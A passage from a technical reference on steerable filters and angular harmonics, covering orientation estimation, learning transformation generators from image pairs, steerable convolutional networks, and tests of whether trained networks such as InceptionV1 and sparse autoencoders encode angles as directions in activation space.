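where rₙ is the length of the nth harmonic's vector. Adding a third harmonic of length 3 to the vector of length 5 raises the sum from 25 to 106, which lowers the smallest possible error from 5.7 to 2.8 degrees. The third harmonic is the weaker of the two but provides three quarters of the information about the angle.

The best harmonics for measuring an angle may therefore differ from the best ones for approximating a filter. In the example of a tuning curve 30 degrees wide, the first harmonic had 64 per cent of the non-constant energy and the second had 28 per cent. If a pattern's responses have the same energies, the information each harmonic provides about angle is proportional to its energy times n², so the first provides only 25 per cent of the information and the second 43 per cent. For this reason, Püspöki and colleagues recommend choosing the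 harmonics with the largest values of n²rₙ².

If a pattern has sharp angular boundaries, rₙ falls only about as fast as 1/n, so each new harmonic adds a similar amount to the sum and the limit on the error approaches zero. If the pattern varies smoothly with angle, the sum converges and some error remains however many harmonics are added. In practice, the pixel grid restricts the number of usable harmonics in both cases.

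To test the theory, Püspöki and colleagues made 1,000 noisy versions of each of two three-armed junctions, a T-junction and an arrow. They matched a steerable filter to each pattern and estimated the angle as the one that gave the largest response. The errors stayed close to the theoretical limit. But their method assumes the pattern and its position are already known, and an error in either could add to the error in the angle.

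### Dominant orientation from oriented energy

To measure orientation, Freeman and Adelson steered their quadrature pair to an angle θ and added the squares of its two responses. This sum is the oriented energy, E(θ).

A half turn can only reverse the sign of a response, and squaring removes the sign, so the energy repeats every 180 degrees and its Fourier series contains only even frequencies:

E(θ) = C₁ + C₂ cos 2θ + C₃ sin 2θ + higher terms.

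Freeman treats C₂ and C₃ as the coordinates of a vector. Half the vector's angle is an estimate of the dominant orientation, and its length, S = √(C₂² + C₃²), measures that orientation's strength. The estimate is exact if the patch contains only one orientation.

A single first-derivative filter shows how this works. For responses of 3 and 4, its squared response at θ is

(3 cos θ + 4 sin θ)² = 12.5 − 3.5 cos 2θ + 12 sin 2θ.

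The vector (−3.5, 12) has length 12.5 and angle 106.3 degrees, and half of that angle is 53.1 degrees, as before. This vector has the same direction as Granlund's double-angle vector for this patch and half the length. Because of the squaring, doubling the contrast now makes the vector four times as long, and an edge at 53.1 degrees gives the same result as one at 233.1 degrees, which has its light and dark sides exchanged.

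The coefficients C₂ and C₃ come directly from the basis responses, so there is no need to search over angles. Freeman used them to find the orientation at every point of a photograph of Einstein, then steered the symmetric filter to that orientation and evened out the contrast. This brought out the lines and contours.

The method found no dominant orientation where lines crossed or met at a corner in one of Freeman's test images. A horizontal and a vertical line of equal strength have double angles of 0 and 180 degrees, so their vectors cancel. A short vector can therefore come from one weak pattern or from several strong ones. The constant term C₁, the average energy over all angles, helps distinguish these cases because it is small for a weak pattern but can be large at a crossing.

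### Solving for the transformation between two images

The other common task is to find how far a pattern has moved between two images. Hel-Or and Teo describe this as the inverse of steering. Steering applies a known transformation to a response vector, while motion estimation starts with the vectors before and after and looks for the transformation that connects them. In a single plane, subtracting the two angles is enough. With more responses or more parameters, the equations are usually nonlinear, so they solve them by repeated correction:

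1. Start with a guess for the parameter and calculate the response vector it predicts.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual vector. Call the difference a.
3. Use the generator to find b, the velocity at which the predicted vector moves as the parameter increases.
4. Add (b·a)/(b·b) to the guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing.

When the patch with responses 3 and 4 turns by 20 degrees, its responses become 1.45 and 4.78. Starting from a guess of zero, a is (−1.55, 0.78) and b is (−4, 3), so the correction is 8.55/25 = 0.342 radians, or 19.6 degrees. The next step reaches 20.0 degrees. But if the patch turns by 180 degrees, the responses become −3 and −4, and a is (−6, −8), which is at right angles to b. The correction is then zero, so the method stays at its initial guess of zero. Hel-Or and Teo warn that the method isn't guaranteed to reach the correct answer and depends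 on a good initial guess.

Hel-Or and Teo also argue, in their paper on canonical decomposition, that linear filters used for this purpose must be steerable. If they are not, at least one transformed filter is not a weighted sum of the original filters, so some image gives zero in all the original filters but not in the transformed one. A blank image also gives zero in all the original filters, so the two images have identical response vectors. After both images undergo the corresponding transformation, their response vectors differ. Therefore no rule, linear or otherwise, can calculate the new responses from the old ones and the transformation parameter.

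This argument applies to rules that must work for every image. If we know the pattern in advance, we can record the responses of almost any filters at each angle and look up the nearest match later, as long as no two angles give the same responses. Hel-Or and Teo's technical report also notes that nonlinear features may change in a lawful way even if the underlying filters are not steerable. Responses can thus encode an angle without being steerable, but the rule for reading the angle may then work only for certain patterns.

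### Angles that repeat

The vector for the nth harmonic returns to its starting point whenever the pattern turns by 360/n degrees, so this harmonic gives the angle only up to a multiple of 360/n degrees. For example, if the second harmonic's vector has turned by 80 degrees, the pattern has turned by either 40 or 220 degrees.

Measuring another harmonic can remove the ambiguity. If the third harmonic's vector has turned by 120 degrees, the pattern has turned by 40, 160 or 280 degrees, and only 40 is consistent with both measurements. In general, a set of harmonics gives the angle up to a multiple of 360/d degrees, where d is their greatest common divisor. Harmonics 2 and 3 determine the angle completely, while harmonics 4 and 6 leave two possibilities, 180 degrees apart.

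Only harmonics with a nonzero response help determine the angle. A symmetrical three-armed junction produces harmonics 3, 6, 9 and so on, which give its angle up to a multiple of 120 degrees. This ambiguity is harmless because rotating the junction by 120 degrees leaves it unchanged. But if we measure an ordinary edge with the third harmonic alone, the three possible angles correspond to three different edges. Adding the first harmonic removes the ambiguity.

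For shifts, the long wavelengths that extend the range also turn a given amount of noise into a larger error in position. Hel-Or and Teo therefore recommend using several frequencies together. Suppose that each wave's response vector has an angular error of 0.1 radians:

| Wavelengths used | Range before the answer repeats | Error in position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 10 pixels | 0.16 pixels |
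| 15 pixels | 15 pixels | 0.24 pixels |
| 30 pixels | 30 pixels | 0.48 pixels |
| 10 and 15 pixels together | 30 pixels | 0.13 pixels |

The combination has the range of the longest wave and is more precise than any single wave. With much more noise, it could pick the wrong cycle and be off by several pixels.

### What belongs to the pattern and what to its angle

Even an unambiguous angle needs a zero point. For an edge, we can measure the angle from the direction in which the brightness rises, but most patterns have no such reference. Suppose the first harmonic's vector points at 110 degrees for an upright letter P and at 200 degrees for an upright L. A direction of 140 degrees could then come from a P turned by 30 degrees or an L turned by −60 degrees. If we don't know the letter, we can't tell how far it has turned from upright. We can still measure how far it turns between two pictures,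 because the unknown zero point cancels when we subtract one direction from the other.

With several harmonics, the responses also contain information about which pattern it is. Take harmonics 1 and 2, with vectors of lengths r₁ and r₂ and angles ψ₁ and ψ₂. Turning the pattern by α leaves both lengths unchanged and changes the angles to ψ₁ + α and ψ₂ + 2α. The four responses become

r₁ cos(ψ₁ + α), r₁ sin(ψ₁ + α), r₂ cos(ψ₂ + 2α), r₂ sin(ψ₂ + 2α).

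As α goes from 0 to 360 degrees, this point traces a single closed curve in four dimensions, which is the pattern's orbit. The second angle minus twice the first stays the same, because the rotation cancels:

(ψ₂ + 2α) − 2(ψ₁ + α) = ψ₂ − 2ψ₁.

The two lengths and this relative phase together determine the orbit. If two response vectors have the same lengths and relative phase, turning one pattern by the difference in ψ₁ makes their first angles equal, and their second angles must then match too.

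For example, take a light region on a dark background, in the shape of a wedge whose point lies at the centre of the filters. A wedge with an opening of w degrees has a first harmonic proportional to 2 sin(w/2) and a second proportional to sin w, provided that the filters for both harmonics have the same radial profile:

| Pattern | Opening of the light region | r₁ | r₂ | ψ₂ − 2ψ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
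| Straight edge | 180° | 2 | 0 | Undefined |
| Light corner on dark | 90° | 1.41 | 1 | 0° |
| Dark corner on light | 270° | 1.41 | 1 | 180° |

The ratio of the lengths distinguishes an edge from a corner, and the relative phase distinguishes a light corner from a dark one. No rotation can change one of these patterns into another. The angle ψ₁ gives the direction the light region points.

According to Hel-Or and Teo, if a transformation has k parameters and there are n responses, the orbit normally has k dimensions, which leaves n − k independent invariants. With two responses and one rotation angle, the only invariant is the vector's length, so its direction can encode only the angle. With four responses there are three invariants. Contrast accounts for one of them, but the direction of the four-dimensional vector still contains three independent numbers: the rotation angle, the ratio r₂/r₁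 and the relative phase.

Different types of corner at different angles would therefore produce directions that don't lie on a single circle, even in images without noise. Someone who expected a circle might mistake the extra variation, which identifies the type of corner, for noise.

### Two patterns in one patch

Filter responses add, so two edges of equal strength at 0 and 90 degrees give a slope filter a response vector at 45 degrees, where there is no edge. Oriented energy avoids this particular mistake, but it has another problem, because squares do not add in the same way. Suppose that at some angle the quadrature pair responds to one line with amplitude a and phase α, and to another with amplitude b and phase β. The energy of the two together is

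a² + b² + 2ab cos(α − β).

If both amplitudes are 1, adding the separate energies would give 2. The actual energy is 4 if the phases are equal and 0 if they are opposite. Freeman compares this to optical interference. In an image of a horizontal line crossing a vertical line, some of the energy curves near the crossing peaked at the correct orientations, some peaked at wrong ones, and several had no preferred orientation.

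The phases α and β change at different rates across the image, so the interference term alternates between positive and negative. Freeman therefore blurs the energy over a small neighbourhood, which averages out most of the interference and keeps the sum a² + b². The blurring must come after the squaring, because blurring the filter responses first would give a different result. After blurring, the energy curves at the crossing showed both lines and almost matched the sum of the blurred energies of the separate lines.

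The energy is also steerable, so we only need to blur it at a few fixed angles. An exact result requires seven, because the squared responses of the two filters together contain the frequencies 0, ±2, ±4 and ±6. Freeman gives the number as five, based on the square of the symmetric filter's response, which contains only 0, ±2 and ±4. The frequencies ±6 come from the square of the antisymmetric filter's response, which contains the third harmonic.

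Most researchers at the time used narrower filters instead, which respond to one line at a time but need a larger basis. Freeman estimates that blurring the energy of broad filters could preserve at least as much spatial detail, because narrow filters also have to cover a larger area. With either method, separating two lines at nearly the same angle requires a large area of the image.

### Where a line ends

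A full line through the centre of a filter looks the same after a half turn, so it has only even harmonics, while a half-line that stops at the centre has both even and odd ones. A symmetric filter such as the second derivative of a Gaussian doesn't respond to odd harmonics, so its response to the half-line is exactly half its response to the full line at every angle. Its responses therefore can't be used to distinguish a half-line from a full line with half the contrast.

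The antisymmetric partner does respond to the half-line, and its raw responses show which side the line is on. But squaring the two filters' responses separately removes this information, so the energy still has two equal peaks. Simoncelli and Farid (1995) point out in *Steerable Wedge Filters* that using higher derivatives doesn't help, because the narrower filters have the same symmetry. The errors are worse at corners. For a corner with arms at 90 and 180 degrees, the standard filters gave peaks near 135 and 315 degrees, where there were no lines.

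In wedge filters, by contrast, the odd and even harmonics combine before squaring. In the simplest case, the two filters vary with angle as cos φ + cos 2φ and sin φ + sin 2φ. The sum of their squares is 2 + 2 cos φ, which is 4 at 0 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees, so a half-line produces a single peak. With either harmonic alone, the sum would be 1 at every angle, so the peak comes entirely from the interaction between the two.

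Simoncelli and Farid chose the harmonics' strengths to concentrate the energy around the correct angle. They did this by minimising the sum, over all angles, of the energy at each angle times the square of its distance from the peak. With 18 basis filters, their wedge filters gave three peaks for both a Y-junction and a T-junction, while a standard set of 11 filters gave two peaks for one and four for the other. The wedge filters also worked on selected edges and junctions in a photograph of a park bench.

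These filters still have to be centered on the feature. When Simoncelli and Farid moved them away from a junction in steps of two pixels, the energy curves gradually became less accurate. Even an edge that fell between pixels could shift the peaks, so an error in position can look like a change in angle.

### Four checks for calling a direction a value

The direction of a response vector can vary because of the transformation parameter, the type of pattern, a second pattern nearby, an error in position or noise. Before we conclude that the direction encodes a value, we need to rule out the other explanations. Four checks help us do this for designed filters and, with some changes, for trained networks.

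To test whether direction predicts the parameter on new inputs, researchers can scale every response vector to the same length, so that only its direction matters. They can then fit a rule for reading the parameter and test it on inputs not used in the fitting. The test set should contain new patterns as well as new angles of familiar ones. If the rule works only on familiar patterns, the zero point may differ between patterns, and the direction may give only relative changes. Random guesses have an average error of 90 degrees around a full circle, or 45 degrees for orientations that repeat every 180 degrees. Success shows that the responses contain the information, but a sufficiently flexible rule could also find it in the raw pixels.

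To test whether the response vector changes by the predicted matrix, we can transform the input by a known amount and compare the new response vector with the one Hel-Or and Teo's equation predicts. For the patch with responses 3 and 4, a turn of 20 degrees should give 1.45 and 4.78, and a turn of 50 degrees should give −1.14 and 4.87. If we don't know the matrix, we can estimate the generator from small transformations of some inputs and use it to predict the responses to large transformations of others. With several harmonics, the lengths and relative phases should stay the same throughout.

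Steering is a stricter requirement than prediction. Suppose a system represents angle on a circle but spaces the angles unevenly, so that turning the input by 20 degrees moves the vector by 35 degrees in one place and 5 degrees in another. A suitable rule can still read the angle from the vector's direction, but no single matrix describes a 20-degree turn from every starting angle. Responses that fail this requirement don't steer in the chosen subspace, though they may still encode the value.

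Every nonzero vector has a direction, and a flexible rule can find apparent patterns in random directions. To measure this effect, we can shuffle the true parameters among the inputs, refit the rule and score it on the test set. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores to expect by chance, and the real score should lie well above that range. We can also measure the same input repeatedly to estimate how much of the variation in direction is noise. If noise spreads the directions by 5.7 degrees, but they vary by 40 degrees across different inputs, noise accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variance. The rest could come from differences between patterns, so we still need the shuffled comparison. In both cases, very short vectors should count for little, since their directions are mostly noise.

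**Does changing the direction change behaviour accordingly?** The other checks show that an observer can read the value from the responses, but they do not show that the rest of the system uses it. An experimenter can test this by turning the vector within its plane by a known angle while keeping its length and all other responses fixed. If the system uses the direction as a value, its output should change as though the input had undergone the corresponding transformation, and a larger turn should have a correspondingly larger effect. Changes of the same size in other directions serve as a control. If turning the vector merely disrupts the system, the control changes will probably damage the output too.

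If the value involves several harmonics, they all have to turn together, the nth by n times the angle. Turning only one would change their relative phase and move the vector off its orbit. This could change a light corner into a dark one instead of rotating it.

In Freeman's processing of the Einstein photograph, we know the correct result in advance. The procedure steers the filter at each point by half the angle of the vector (C₂, C₃), so turning this vector by 40 degrees everywhere would turn every filter by 20 degrees. The procedure would then enhance structures 20 degrees away from the actual lines.

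## Learning the subspace when the transformation is not given

So far, we have derived every generator from a formula for the transformation. For a trained network, we usually have no formula for how the responses change, and a video may show movements that nobody has measured. In these cases, we have to estimate the generator from pairs of vectors, one from before a transformation and one from after it.

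### Estimating a generator from pairs

Suppose we know the size of each transformation. An edge with responses (3, 4) turns by 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, and its responses become (2.59, 4.28). Dividing the change by 0.1 gives about (−4.14, 2.80), an estimate of the response vector's velocity. The generator is the matrix that multiplies (3, 4) to give this velocity. One pair provides only two equations for the four entries of the matrix, so we need a second edge. If its responses go from (5, 0) to (4.98, 0.50), the solution is roughly

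[−0.05 −1.00; 1.00 −0.05].

The correct matrix is [0 −1; 1 0]. The diagonal has small errors because we treated a short arc of the orbit as a straight line. For a turn of 1 radian, the same calculation gives −0.46 on the diagonal and 0.84 in place of 1.

At the end of the 1990s, Rao and Ruderman, in *Learning Lie Groups for Invariant Visual Perception*, took on the harder case in which the amounts are unknown too. Write I for the list of pixels in the first image of a pair, I′ for the second, G for the generator and τ for the amount. The full model is I′ = e^(τG)·I plus noise. Because fitting the exponential is difficult, they kept only its first-order term, so that I′ − I is approximately τGI. They then minimised

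|I′ − I − τGI|² / 2σ² + τ² / 2s²

over all the pairs, along with a similar penalty on large entries in G. Here σ is the noise level and s is the typical size of a transformation.

The method alternates between estimating τ for the current pair with G fixed and changing G slightly, with τ fixed, to reduce the remaining error. Without the penalty, the best τ is the dot product of GI with I′ − I, divided by the squared length of GI. This is the correction step that Hel-Or and Teo used for motion. Doubling G and halving every τ leaves τG unchanged, so the pairs determine G only up to a constant factor. The units and sign of a learned parameter are therefore arbitrary.

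Rao and Ruderman trained on 50,000 pairs of one-dimensional images. Each pair consisted of an image with 20 random pixel values and a copy shifted half a pixel to the left or right. The rows of the learned matrix contained the same pattern of weights, each shifted one place from the last, as they should for a derivative. For rotation, they used random images of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 9 by 9 pixels, turned by 0.2 radians in either direction. The matrix learned from the 5 by 5 images could then rotate an image by up to 180 degrees either way, with minor errors near the edges.

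Rao and Ruderman noticed artefacts when they used the learned matrix to shift images with a lot of fine detail, and the first-order approximation is a likely cause. A half-pixel shift turns the response vector of a 20-pixel wave by 9 degrees and the response vector of the finest wave in these images, which is 2.2 pixels long, by 81 degrees. With equal shifts in both directions, the best-fitting matrix turns each wave at a rate proportional to the sine of its angle instead of the angle itself. The rate is 0.4 per cent too low for the long wave and 30 per cent too low for the short one, so a large shift moves fine detail less far than coarse detail.

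### Why large transformations are harder

Keeping the full exponential removes this error but makes the right transformation harder to find. If a row of random pixels is compared with a copy shifted by three places, a trial shift of one place matches the copy no better than a shift of ten, so the mismatch rises and falls many times as the trial shift changes. A method that always moves downhill stops in the nearest dip, called a local minimum, which is usually the wrong one.

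To estimate large shifts with their learned matrix, Rao and Ruderman started from several evenly spaced guesses and kept the best result. They got 8.98 for a true shift of 9 and −18.98 for −19. But the number of starting guesses grows exponentially with the number of transformations. Miao and Rao extended the method to several transformations in *Learning the Lie Groups of Visual Invariance* (2007), treating the amount of each transformation as a hidden variable, but they still used the first-order approximation to learn the generators.

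Sohl-Dickstein, Wang and Olshausen (2010), in *An unsupervised algorithm for learning Lie group transformations*, found a way to learn with the full exponential. They wrote the generator as UΛU⁻¹, where the columns of U are its eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix Λ contains its eigenvalues. Then

e^(τG) = U·e^(τΛ)·U⁻¹,

and the exponential of a diagonal matrix only requires the exponential of each entry. Learning U and Λ directly reduces the cost of each step from about N⁶ operations to about N^2.4, where N is the number of pixels. For a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, that is a reduction from about three trillion operations to about 100,000.

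To avoid local minima, the method averages the transformed image over a range of amounts around τ, weighted by a Gaussian of width σ. This multiplies the component with eigenvalue λ by e^(λ²σ²/2). For a shift, λ is imaginary and the factor is less than one, so the averaging blurs the image. With σ = 5 pixels, a wave 40 pixels long keeps 73 per cent of its amplitude, while one 10 pixels long keeps less than 1 per cent. The coarse waves that remain produce fewer local minima, so the search can get close to the right answer. The method adjusts σ together with τ, and the blur shrinks as the match improves. The blur follows the transformation, so for a rotation it smears the image around the centre.

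They first tested the search with known generators. They took 1,000 patches from BBC wildlife videos and applied six transformations to each at once, including shifts of up to 5 pixels, rotations of up to 180 degrees and stretches of up to 50 per cent. For 85 per cent of the patches, the typical reconstruction error was below about 6 per cent of the brightness range. In a separate experiment, they learned one generator at a time from patches that had undergone only one kind of transformation. The learned generators were derivatives in the direction of motion, as the theory predicts.

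They then trained 15 generators on pairs of consecutive video frames, without specifying any transformation. Some of the learned generators shifted the whole patch, some changed its brightness or contrast, some did a mixture of these in one part of the patch, and some had no clear interpretation. Models with more generators predicted the next frame better, but this does not show that each generator corresponds to a separate cause in the scene. A generator that changes contrast also changes the length of a response vector, so the vector's direction may not encode a generator's parameter even when the generator is learned correctly.

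Writing the generator as UΛU⁻¹ also excludes Jordan blocks larger than 1×1, such as the one for the functions 1 and x, so the model cannot learn spaces that need them, whatever the data. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues point out that almost all matrices can be written this way, but that a shift moving content permanently out of the frame cannot.

### Learning planes from image sequences

We can look for the planes in which a generator rotates vectors instead of estimating the whole generator. Many methods look for features that change slowly over time but still carry information about the image. In *Unsupervised learning of a steerable basis for invariant image representations*, Bethge, Gerwinn and Macke (2007) showed that these two requirements generally leave many equally good bases, and used steerability to choose among them.

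Their method uses the bivector of two vectors, which describes the plane they span and the direction of the turn from one to the other. In two dimensions the bivector is a single number, a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, equal to the product of the vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle between them. For the edge that turns from (3, 4) to (−4, 3), it is 9 + 16 = 25, and for the reverse turn it is −25. In more dimensions the bivector is an antisymmetric matrix, and averaging it over many pairs of images leaves the planes in which the vectors consistently turn.

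With rotations, this gave a complete image basis steerable in angle. The bivectors of different movements in a sequence can cancel, so Bethge and colleagues sorted the bivectors into clusters. The clustering method learned generalised quadrature pairs from natural image sequences. These pairs are similar to the filters in models of the visual cortex.

Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014), in *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning*, instead grouped filters into pairs and adjusted them so that each pair's energy, the sum of its two squared responses, changed as little as possible between frames. On patches of natural images that shifted by up to 2 pixels per step, the filters in each pair became waves with phases about 90 degrees apart. Their energies still varied because new content kept entering the patch. When content that left one side returned on the other,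 the energies became constant to almost any precision.

When Lies and colleagues used rotating square patches, most of the learned pairs were angular waves, but the last few had no clear structure. When a square turns, its corners leave the frame and unpredictable pixels replace them, so no plane can preserve their energy. After they cut the patches into discs, every pair was an angular wave. A few unstructured planes in a learned basis may therefore come from the edges of the data rather than a failure of the theory.

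Lies and colleagues compared this slowness criterion on natural films with one that rewards sparseness, meaning that most energies are near zero at any time. Sparseness gave small, localised filters, while slowness gave waves that extended across the patch. Sparse autoencoders are also trained for sparseness, so we can't assume that their dictionaries will line up with the planes that a transformation preserves.

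### Angles as hidden variables

Cohen and Welling built the planes into a probabilistic model. To predict the second image of a pair, the model writes the first in the coordinates of the learned planes, rotates it within each plane by a separate angle, changes back to the original coordinates and adds noise. The angles are hidden variables that must be inferred from the two images. If the planes are right, this takes no search, even for a large rotation, because the most likely angle in each plane is the angle between the two images' response vectors.

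The model also gives the precision of the angle in each plane, which is the product of the two vectors' lengths divided by σ². Short vectors therefore contribute little to the result, and no separate rule is needed to discard them.

Cohen and Welling learned the planes by averaging the probability of each image pair over every possible set of angles. An exact formula for this average let them train on large rotations. They trained on 250,000 patches of random noise, 16 by 16 pixels, and rotated each patch by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. The resulting 100 filters were mostly clean angular harmonics. Random noise contains no edges or objects, so the shape of these filters must come from the rotation.

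During this training, each plane could turn independently, which allowed 50 separate angles, although a rotation has only one. To relate the planes' angles, Cohen and Welling rotated images by 0.1 degrees and measured how fast each plane turned. The rates ranged from −11 to 12. Most were correct, but a few filters got a rate of zero instead of a higher one. Without this step, we would know that the directions encode angles, but not that they all encode the same angle.

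They then tested the model on 70,000 handwritten digits, each rotated by a random amount. They classified a digit by finding the most similar training digit, allowing for any single rotation. This was about as accurate as comparing the pixels of upright digits, so the model had removed almost all the variation that rotation caused.

Hocke and Martinetz, in *Learning Transformation Invariance from Global to Local*, note that this model and the slowness method can each learn invariance to only one transformation, which follows from the theory because shifts and rotations preserve different planes. They therefore applied the slowness method to small overlapping regions and reported invariance to several transformations.

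All these methods work on pixels, but the same approach applies to a network's activations. *Robust Self-Supervised Learning with Lie Groups* (2022) learns a set of generator matrices that act on the vectors a network produces for pairs of related inputs, such as nearby video frames. It assumes that some transformation turns the first vector in each pair into the second.

### Networks with steerability built in

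Another approach is to design the network so that its responses must turn in a known way. According to *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions*, Worrall and colleagues introduced circular harmonic filters for this purpose in 2017. These networks, called harmonic networks, restrict each filter to one angular harmonic. Steerable convolutional networks extend the idea to other groups and feature types.

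To see how the restriction arises, write a pair of responses as one complex number, so that (3, 4) becomes 3 + 4i. A feature has order k if turning the image by θ multiplies it by e^(ikθ) and moves it to its new position. Suppose a layer takes features of order k and should produce features of order m. Its filter K must then satisfy

K(r, φ + θ) = e^(imθ) · K(r, φ) · e^(−ikθ).

Setting φ = 0 gives K(r, θ) = K(r, 0)·e^(i(m−k)θ), so the filter is an angular harmonic of order m − k. Training can change its radial profile and overall phase, but not how it varies with angle.

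The first layer receives brightness values, which have order 0. If it produces features of order 1, its filter varies with angle as e^(iφ). With the radial profile −2r·e^(−r²), the real and imaginary parts of this filter are the two slope filters from the start of this reference.

A second layer that turns features of order 1 into features of order 2 also needs a filter that varies as e^(iφ). On a ring of four neighbours, the weights at the right, top, left and bottom must be 1, i, −1 and −i, multiplied by one complex number that training can choose. If that number is 1 and only the right-hand neighbour has a response, 3 + 4i, the output is also 3 + 4i. A quarter turn of the image moves this response to the top and changes it to −4 + 3i. The output is then i·(−4 + 3i) = −3 − 4i, which has the same length and has turned by 180 degrees, as a feature of order 2 should. If the weight at the top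 were 1 instead of i, the output would have turned by only 90 degrees.

The nonlinear steps between layers must also give the same result whether the rotation is applied before or after them. A common step replaces each negative coordinate with zero. It leaves (3, 4) unchanged but turns (−4, 3), the same vector rotated by 90 degrees, into (0, 3), so the length of the output depends on the orientation of the input. An operation that changes only the length avoids this.

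*A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* derives these layers from pattern matching. An ordinary convolutional network compares a filter with the patch at each position, and a steerable network also compares them at every rotation. The result is a function of angle, and taking its Fourier series reduces the comparison at each radius to multiplying the patch's harmonics by the filter's. In later layers, a rotation moves the features around the centre and also turns the features themselves. Both changes depend on the same angle, so their frequencies add, which gives the rule about orders.

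The guarantee is weaker for real images because rotating a pixel grid by most angles requires interpolation. Quarter turns about the centre of a square grid are an exception, since they move each pixel exactly onto another. The paper gives an upper bound on the error that interpolation causes.

The responses in these networks form a circle because of how the networks are designed. We know the correct answer in advance, so the networks are useful for checking a test of direction, but they provide no evidence that an ordinary network would learn the same arrangement.

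### One matrix for a network's activations

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for such an arrangement in ordinary networks. They trained two small autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it), one convolutional and one fully connected. Each image was 64 by 64 pixels, had one of eight simple shapes in each quarter, and appeared in four orientations 90 degrees apart. The middle layer of each network produced 256 numbers.

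Erdogan and Lucic then looked for one matrix M that predicts how these activations change. If a is the activation vector for an image, Ma should match the vector after one quarter turn, M²a after two, and so on. They adjusted M to minimise the average squared error over all the turns. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average activation.

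| Prediction | Convolutional network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| No change (identity matrix) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Powers of the learned matrix M | about 0.987 | about 0.987 |

The activations change when the image turns, and one matrix accounts for nearly all of the change. But raw pixels would get a perfect score of 1, because a quarter turn only rearranges the pixels, which a matrix can do. If a network stores the image in a nearly linear form, a matrix could fit its activations for the same reason, even if the network doesn't represent orientation as a feature. Comparing M with the identity matrix can't rule this out. Fitting a matrix to an untrained network of the same design would show how much of the result comes from training.

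They also used M to build an equivariant sparse autoencoder (SAE), so that a feature doesn't need a separate dictionary entry for each orientation. The SAE learns to give all four orientations of an image the same code, from which it reconstructs the activations of the unturned image. Multiplying these by the right power of M gives the activations of the turned image. They compared this SAE, which had 2,048 dictionary entries, with ordinary SAEs of 2,048 and 8,192 entries.

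The comparison used 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a given shape in a given position and orientation. Classifiers generally answered these better using the equivariant SAE's reconstructions than using those of the ordinary SAEs. Part of the advantage may come from choosing the power of M, which requires knowing how far the image has turned. The ordinary SAEs generally had sparser codes and, for most settings, more accurate reconstructions.

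Erdogan and Lucic describe their results as early and limited to synthetic images, relatively small models and a small discrete group. They leave open whether M can be learned as well in large models. They also didn't require M⁴ to equal the identity matrix, although four quarter turns return every image to its original orientation.

### Why four orientations do not establish a continuous value

A network with only four orientation categories can have activations that fit a rotation exactly but don't determine what it would do with an image turned by 45 degrees. If it has four units, each active for only one orientation, its activations are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). A matrix that cyclically shifts the entries by one place predicts each quarter turn exactly, with an R² of 1, and its fourth power is the identity. In the plane of the first harmonic, the four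 activation vectors are equally spaced around a circle.

Even if the network does represent a continuous angle, quarter turns can't identify the generator, because they sample the angle too coarsely to distinguish some harmonics (aliasing). Suppose M turns some plane by 90 degrees. The plane could belong to harmonic 1, 5 or −3, because turns of 90, 450 and −270 degrees all end at the same position. But for an image turned by 30 degrees, these harmonics predict that the plane turns by 30, 150 and −90 degrees, respectively.

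A stronger test would be to train the network on images at many angles and then check the generator's predictions, as in the previous section, at angles not used to estimate it. If the network represents a continuous value, the response vector should move smoothly through the predicted positions. If it represents four categories, the vector should stay near one corner of the square and then move abruptly to the next.

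## Testing a trained vision network: curve orientation in InceptionV1

A computer program can draw a curve at any angle, so drawn curves avoid the problem with images that come in only four orientations. Researchers have used such drawings since 2020 to study InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts photographs by what they show. Its training never rewarded it for detecting curves, but several of its early layers contain neurons that do. (A neuron here is one entry in a layer's activation vector, which a convolutional network computes at every position in the image.)

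### Ten neurons and the gaps between them

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten neurons in the layer mixed3b. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and its response falls off roughly as a Gaussian as the curve rotates away from that orientation in either direction. As one neuron's response fades, the next one's grows, so together they cover most of the full circle of orientations.

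The team searched for the images that activate each neuron most and always got curves. For one neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing its activations, and the strongest activations came from curves near the neuron's preferred orientation. Curves more than 45 degrees away gave the most negative values, which the network replaces with zero. The team also drew curves with many orientations and radii. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above average, and colour made little difference. But some barely visible changes to a drawing shifted the activations by several standard deviations, so the bumps are only approximately smooth.

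The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the circle. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations, help fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the part of mixed3b where the curve neurons are concentrated. Some of its dictionary entries closely matched known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. One double-curve neuron split mainly into three entries, one for each curve and one for both. With a higher sparsity penalty, the entry for both curves weakened and the other two strengthened. Gorton calls this a very early report and offers examples, not a systematic survey.

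The SAE filled the gaps with more entries of the same kind, each tuned to its own narrow range of orientations.

### Why single directions tile a circle

Suppose that curves at different orientations produce activations on a circle of radius 1. Eighteen dictionary entries, spaced 20 degrees apart, put every point on the circle within 10 degrees of an entry. If the SAE uses only the nearest entry, the error is at most sin 10°, or about 0.17. The squared error is then at most 3 per cent of the activation's squared length, and 1 per cent on average. A second active entry would remove the remaining error, but the SAE can usually reduce its total error more by using that activation for something else in the image. Most SAEs also rule out negative activations, so two entries at right angles can represent only a quarter of the circle. Representing all of it takes at least three entries.

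Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for manifolds, meaning here smooth curves and surfaces in activation space, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They say that an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of entries reconstructs every point on it, and shatters the manifold if different entries cover different regions with almost no overlap. They call the intermediate case dilution, where many overlapping entries together reconstruct the manifold but no small group reconstructs all of it.

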